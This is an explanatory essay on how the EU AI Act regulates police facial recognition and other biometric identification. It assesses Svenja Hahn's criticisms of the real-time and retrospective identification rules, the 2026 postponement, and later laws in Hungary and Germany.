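The outcome on predictive policing was harder to judge. Renew Europe listed a ban on it among its successes, but the Parliament's press release did not list it among the banned uses. In a post collected in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now wrote that the latest leaked version was so vague that it would not ban any existing system. His criticism fits the wording the Council had put forward, since few police forces would admit to investigating someone on a computer's prediction alone.

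According to the committee minutes, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Meyer-Cabri said that Germany had always sought a ban on real-time identification and had wanted to permit retrospective use, but that a strict ban had found no majority in the Council. When a member asked whether Germany would use the deal's option to forbid real-time use at home, the government could not yet say. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU complained that the deal would create an infrastructure for biometric identification. An FDP member replied that he was delighted to hear this from a conservative and hoped Jarzombek would persuade the CDU's sister parties in the EPP.

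### Hahn's first reaction

In Renew's press release on the deal, Hahn praised "innovation-friendly rules" and said that smaller companies building on systems like ChatGPT would not be "hassled by unnecessary regulatory burdens". She did not mention biometrics there, but a statement she gave the press that same week shows that she was still interested in the ban and did not want to hide a defeat.

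In that statement, which appears in Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), she said the negotiators had "succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance", but admitted that a complete ban on real-time identification had been impossible "against the massive headwind from the member states". She said the governments had wanted to use biometric surveillance "as unregulated as possible", and that only Germany had called for a ban.

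Hahn's description of the governments is unfair about real-time identification. Their proposal required a judge's approval, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and annual reports, and it limited use to a closed list of offences. Her description is much closer to the truth about retrospective identification, where they offered little more than a duty to notify the authorities. That was also the use Germany wanted to keep.

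Whether the deal prevented mass surveillance depends on what the term means. If it means identifying everyone in public all the time, the limits on time, place and purpose were meant to prevent it. The campaigners who had popularized the term used it more broadly. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* argued that the Act would leave the vast majority of dangerous practices legal and would, for the first time, set EU conditions for using them. Hahn's own argument from 2022 supports the campaigners on one point, that even a search for a single suspect requires equipment that a later government could take over.

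## Were Hahn's criticisms of the exceptions right?

Hahn was right that the final law lets police search recordings for a person suspected of any crime, however minor. She was only partly right that they could do so without a court's approval, because the law exempts just one kind of search from this requirement, although a very common one. A 2025 Hungarian law has since supported her wider warning that a European government might use the technology against demonstrators.

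### The dispute of January 2024

Negotiators agreed on the main points in December 2023, and the Council, under Spain's presidency, had a full draft of the legal text by 22 December. In January Hahn said that the draft departed from the deal by letting police use retrospective identification without court approval. She called it an "attack on civil rights" that could lead to uses of the technology otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, which relied on a report by Politico. Table.Media's *The hard-fought compromise is at risk* (2024) reported that she also found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the text depart from the agreement on crucial points.

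Bodoky (2024), in *EU*, summarises two more objections she raised with netzpolitik.org. The draft did not say how much time must pass before a search counts as retrospective, so a few minutes might be enough. It also no longer listed serious offences, so police could use facial recognition to pursue trivial ones.

Her charge that the text had changed is credible. In December the Parliament had announced that police could search recordings only for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime, and the January draft contained no such limit. Reclaim Your Face made the same accusation, adding that Spanish negotiators had promised to change nothing of substance after 8 December. But Bodoky points out that the Council's announcement of the deal had not mentioned the limit. The Parliament and the Council may therefore have had different ideas of what they had agreed.

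### The FDP's opposition and the final votes

The FDP's members of the European Parliament, led by Hahn, opposed the compromise mainly because of biometric identification. The party was also part of the German government, which had not yet decided whether to approve the Act. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, said it was surprised by the uncertainty. It disliked the Act's definition of AI but warned that the Act's failure could do more damage, because the European elections would leave companies without clear rules for months.

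Germany gave way within a week, and on 2 February the governments' ambassadors endorsed the text unanimously. FDP ministers ran both the justice and the digital ministry, so the party accepted in government what its members in Brussels had opposed. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that after the agreement, the Commission reminded governments that they could adopt stricter national rules on facial recognition and emotion recognition. This option gave Germany some reassurance but did not protect people in countries whose governments wanted the technology.

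The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, Table.Media reported. In the statement Renew Europe (2024) published that day, Hahn spoke of "important successes". This was consistent with rejecting the rules on biometric identification, because she had also wanted light rules for companies and had obtained some of them.

### Can police search recordings without a court?

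The January draft already contained the two provisions that decide this question, and the adopted law kept both. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation either beforehand or within 48 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The official wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, exempts police from this requirement only when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect and rely on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the crime.

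Suppose a shop's camera films a robber whom nobody recognises. A detective needs no authorisation under the Act to compare his face with police photographs of known offenders. If the comparison produces a name, she does need authorisation to search a month of station footage for him. The exemption therefore covers identifying an unknown suspect but not tracking a known person through recordings. As far as surveillance is concerned, this distinction is reasonable, because the second search measures the faces of everyone who used the station that month.

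The exemption is harder to defend if the aim is to protect people from mistakes. Assume, as for the imaginary station, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If the police database holds five million photographs, a single search for the robber will produce about five false matches. Each points to an innocent person, and no judge has reviewed the case. The Act prohibits the police from taking a decision that harms someone solely because of a match, but it does not prevent a detective from treating all five people as leads.

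The authorisation rule also has weaknesses. Police may search first and ask for permission afterwards, even when the search was not urgent. For real-time identification, they may start without permission only in urgent cases and must then ask within 24 hours, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation* sets out. An administrative authority may grant permission instead of a court if its decision is binding and a court can review it. The European Commission's *Recital 35* requires such an authority to be independent when it approves real-time use, but Article 26(10) does not include the word "independent".

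Hahn's criticism, as Biometric Update reported it, was too sweeping, but it was accurate for the search that detectives probably run most often. She was also comparing the text with the December deal, not with her own earlier position. The amendments she signed in 2022 would have left retrospective identification legal without any comparable rule on authorisation, so the law she criticised was stricter on this point than her own proposal.

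### Which crimes count?

Hahn was right about the list of offences. Article 26(10) refers only to "a criminal offence" and sets no minimum sentence. Her ally Patrick Breyer complained in the same weeks, in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, that the publicly announced limit to serious crime had been dropped, and the adopted text confirms this. Police must keep each search to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, which gives a judge a reason to refuse a search over a stolen bicycle. But the decision is up to the judge, and no judge is involved in an initial identification.

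According to Bodoky's summary, Hahn said that police could even pursue minor administrative offences. That claim goes too far. Illegal parking, for example, is an administrative offence in German law and not a crime, so it would not satisfy the wording of Article 26(10).

What counts as a crime also differs between countries. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi gave the example of abortion in Poland, where helping a woman to end a pregnancy outside the few legal grounds is a crime. The EU's legislators could have excluded such cases with a list of offences. Without one, each national parliament decides, through its criminal code, whom the police may look for.

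The Act also prohibits untargeted police searches of recordings that have no link to a crime. But a "genuine and foreseeable threat of a criminal offence" counts as a link, and police can often claim to foresee an offence at a large demonstration.

### How late is "retrospective"?

Like the Commission's 2021 proposal, the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024) counts short delays as real time but does not specify how many minutes a short delay can last. Hahn's criticism of the draft therefore also applies to the law.

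Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* includes a recital under which the conditions for retrospective identification must not be used to get around the real-time ban. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles. This one would help a court deal with a police force that held back its images for ten minutes to come under the looser rules, but it would help less if the delay had an ordinary technical cause.

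In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the banned practices. They are not binding, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. They suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. This makes sense, because officers can then no longer stop the person on the spot, but it also partly confirms Hahn's fear. A commuter may cross a station concourse and board a train within five minutes, after which a search would count as retrospective. People who stand in a square for three hours at a rally would be protected for much longer.

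### An example: graffiti at a demonstration

If one of 20,000 people marching through a German city sprays a slogan on the wall of a bank, they face up to two years in prison for property damage.

The police may not use real-time identification to find a graffiti sprayer. The Act allows live searches for suspects only in cases involving 16 types of offence, including murder, rape and terrorism, and only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Graffiti meets neither condition, so a judge could not approve the search.

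That evening a detective receives a witness's video showing the sprayer's face. She may compare the face with police photographs if German law allows it. The video is an objective and verifiable fact linked to the offence, so the Act requires no authorisation. Under the Parliament's 2023 text she could not have made the comparison at all, because graffiti is not a serious crime.

The detective now has the man's name from the comparison and wants to know whom he marched with. She would have to search the recordings of the whole march for his face, which means measuring the faces of 20,000 people who were exercising a constitutional right. Article 26(10) requires her to request authorisation within 48 hours. A careful judge would probably refuse, because identifying the man's companions is hardly necessary to prove that he painted a wall. But the detective may already have seen the result by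 then.

She is not allowed to identify everyone on the recordings just to see who attended. But if the police said they expected members of the crowd to commit further crimes, they would have a partial argument for a wider search. The other marchers' protection would then depend on how strictly a court interpreted "foreseeable" and "strictly necessary".

### The other bans in the final law

The adopted Act treats the disputed practices as follows.

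| Practice | What the Act bans | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification | Police use in publicly accessible spaces | Police searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects of 16 types of serious offence; police use against terrorist threats and imminent threats to life; private use, within data protection law |
| Retrospective identification | Untargeted police searches without a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person | Targeted police searches under Article 26(10) |
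| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education | Medical and safety uses there; police and border use, as high-risk |
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to unrelated or disproportionate disadvantage, whether an authority or a company uses them | Ratings with related and proportionate consequences |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Predictions that also rest on other evidence; forecasts of where crime will occur |

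The exception for missing people goes beyond what the Council demanded in December 2023, so a judge can approve a live search for a child who has wandered off, which Hahn's amendments did not allow.

The word "solely" weakens the ban on predictive policing. A police force that adds a witness's report to a computer's profile can argue that its prediction is not based solely on profiling. Hahn had signed an amendment that also covered predictions based on past crimes.

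Police use of real-time biometric identification stays illegal in each country until national law permits it. Governments may also adopt stricter rules than the Act's on real-time and retrospective identification. But Denmark is not bound by the Act's rules on police identification, and Ireland is not bound by them in some areas of police and judicial cooperation, because both countries have long-standing opt-outs from EU law in this field.

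### The postponement of 2026

The limits on retrospective identification do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including all of Article 26, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes this change to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. The legislators did not aim it at the police, but they could have let paragraph 10 start on time, because police do not need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission. Until December 2027, the safeguards that Hahn called inadequate do not apply at all at EU level. Until then, the limits on police must come from national law and the EU's data protection rules for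 police, which allow the processing of biometric data only where strictly necessary.

Some police forces may have even longer. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2026 regulation clarifies that this grace period covers every unit of a model if the first unit was on the market in time. On that wording, a police force could buy an older facial recognition model in 2028 and use it for two years before Article 26(10) applied. The real-time ban has no grace period and has applied since February 2025.

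### What police and governments have done since 2025

Hahn's latest known intervention on biometric identification came in November 2024, when she joined a question to the Commission about a government citing national security to justify facial recognition around schools. She had reason to ask, because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and governments have considerable freedom to decide what counts as national security.

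Hungary soon provided a clearer test of her warnings. In March 2025 its parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours, without public debate. They took effect in April and extended police facial recognition to minor infractions and peaceful assemblies such as Budapest Pride, according to ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025). ECNL, a European legal organisation that defends civil society, wrote the analysis with EDRi and two civil-liberties groups before that year's march, so it assesses what the law allows, not how police used it.

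EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* argues that the Hungarian law breaches the ban on real-time identification. If the system is fast enough to count as real-time, that is plainly right, because joining a forbidden march is not one of the serious offences the Act lists. If the police wait long enough for their searches to count as retrospective, only Article 26(10) could stop them, and it does not apply until December 2027. The vague boundary between the two, which Hahn criticised in January 2024, could therefore decide whether Hungarian demonstrators have any protection under the Act.

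Hungary's example also shows a weakness in Hahn's case for a complete ban. She had argued that EU law should restrain governments that turn against democracy. The real-time ban had applied for about six weeks when the Hungarian parliament voted, and it did not deter the majority. A ban without exceptions would have made the breach easier to prove, but it would still have needed enforcement.

In Germany, police have regularly used live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station since the summer of 2025. An opposition paper submitted to the Bundestag calls this the country's first regular use and warns that permitting such identification would end anonymity in public. Opponents have also gone to court. The Act does not forbid the system if national law authorises it and each search keeps to the permitted purposes. By Hahn's 2022 argument, a later government could take over a permanent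 installation like this one. The FDP could do little about it at the federal level, having left the government in November 2024 and lost all its Bundestag seats three months later.

The federal government has also drafted two bills that would let federal police and criminal investigators compare faces and other biometric data with publicly available material on the internet. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that studies automated decisions, called the plans disproportionate and recommended withdrawing them and banning biometric mass recognition by public and private bodies. The comparison could help identify a murderer from his holiday photographs, but it would also make everyone whose picture is online searchable, including people who never chose to publish one.

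The bills are in tension with the Act. Its recital on retrospective identification says that police should work from "a closed data set of legally acquired video footage", a description that hardly fits the internet. Searching the internet quickly for a face also requires someone to collect and index faces beforehand, and the Act bans AI systems that build such databases through untargeted collection. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, describes the bills as part of a wave of new federal and state police laws that would extend AI monitoring of public spaces and turn the internet into a police database.

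Silini (2026) reported in August, in *Fedpol setzt ab 2027 auf Gesichtserkennung*, that Italy had also recently allowed facial recognition. Hahn's 2022 remark that the member states "want these tools" has so far been a good prediction, and few governments seem eager to use their right to be stricter.

Even the Act's firmer bans have had little effect where nobody enforces them. PimEyes, a search engine that uses a photograph of a person's face to find other pictures of them, was still operating in October 2026, more than a year after the ban on certain face databases took effect. In *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, Köver (2026) found that the German regulator responsible, the Federal Network Agency, was reluctant to comment, and accused the federal government of manoeuvring around the ban.
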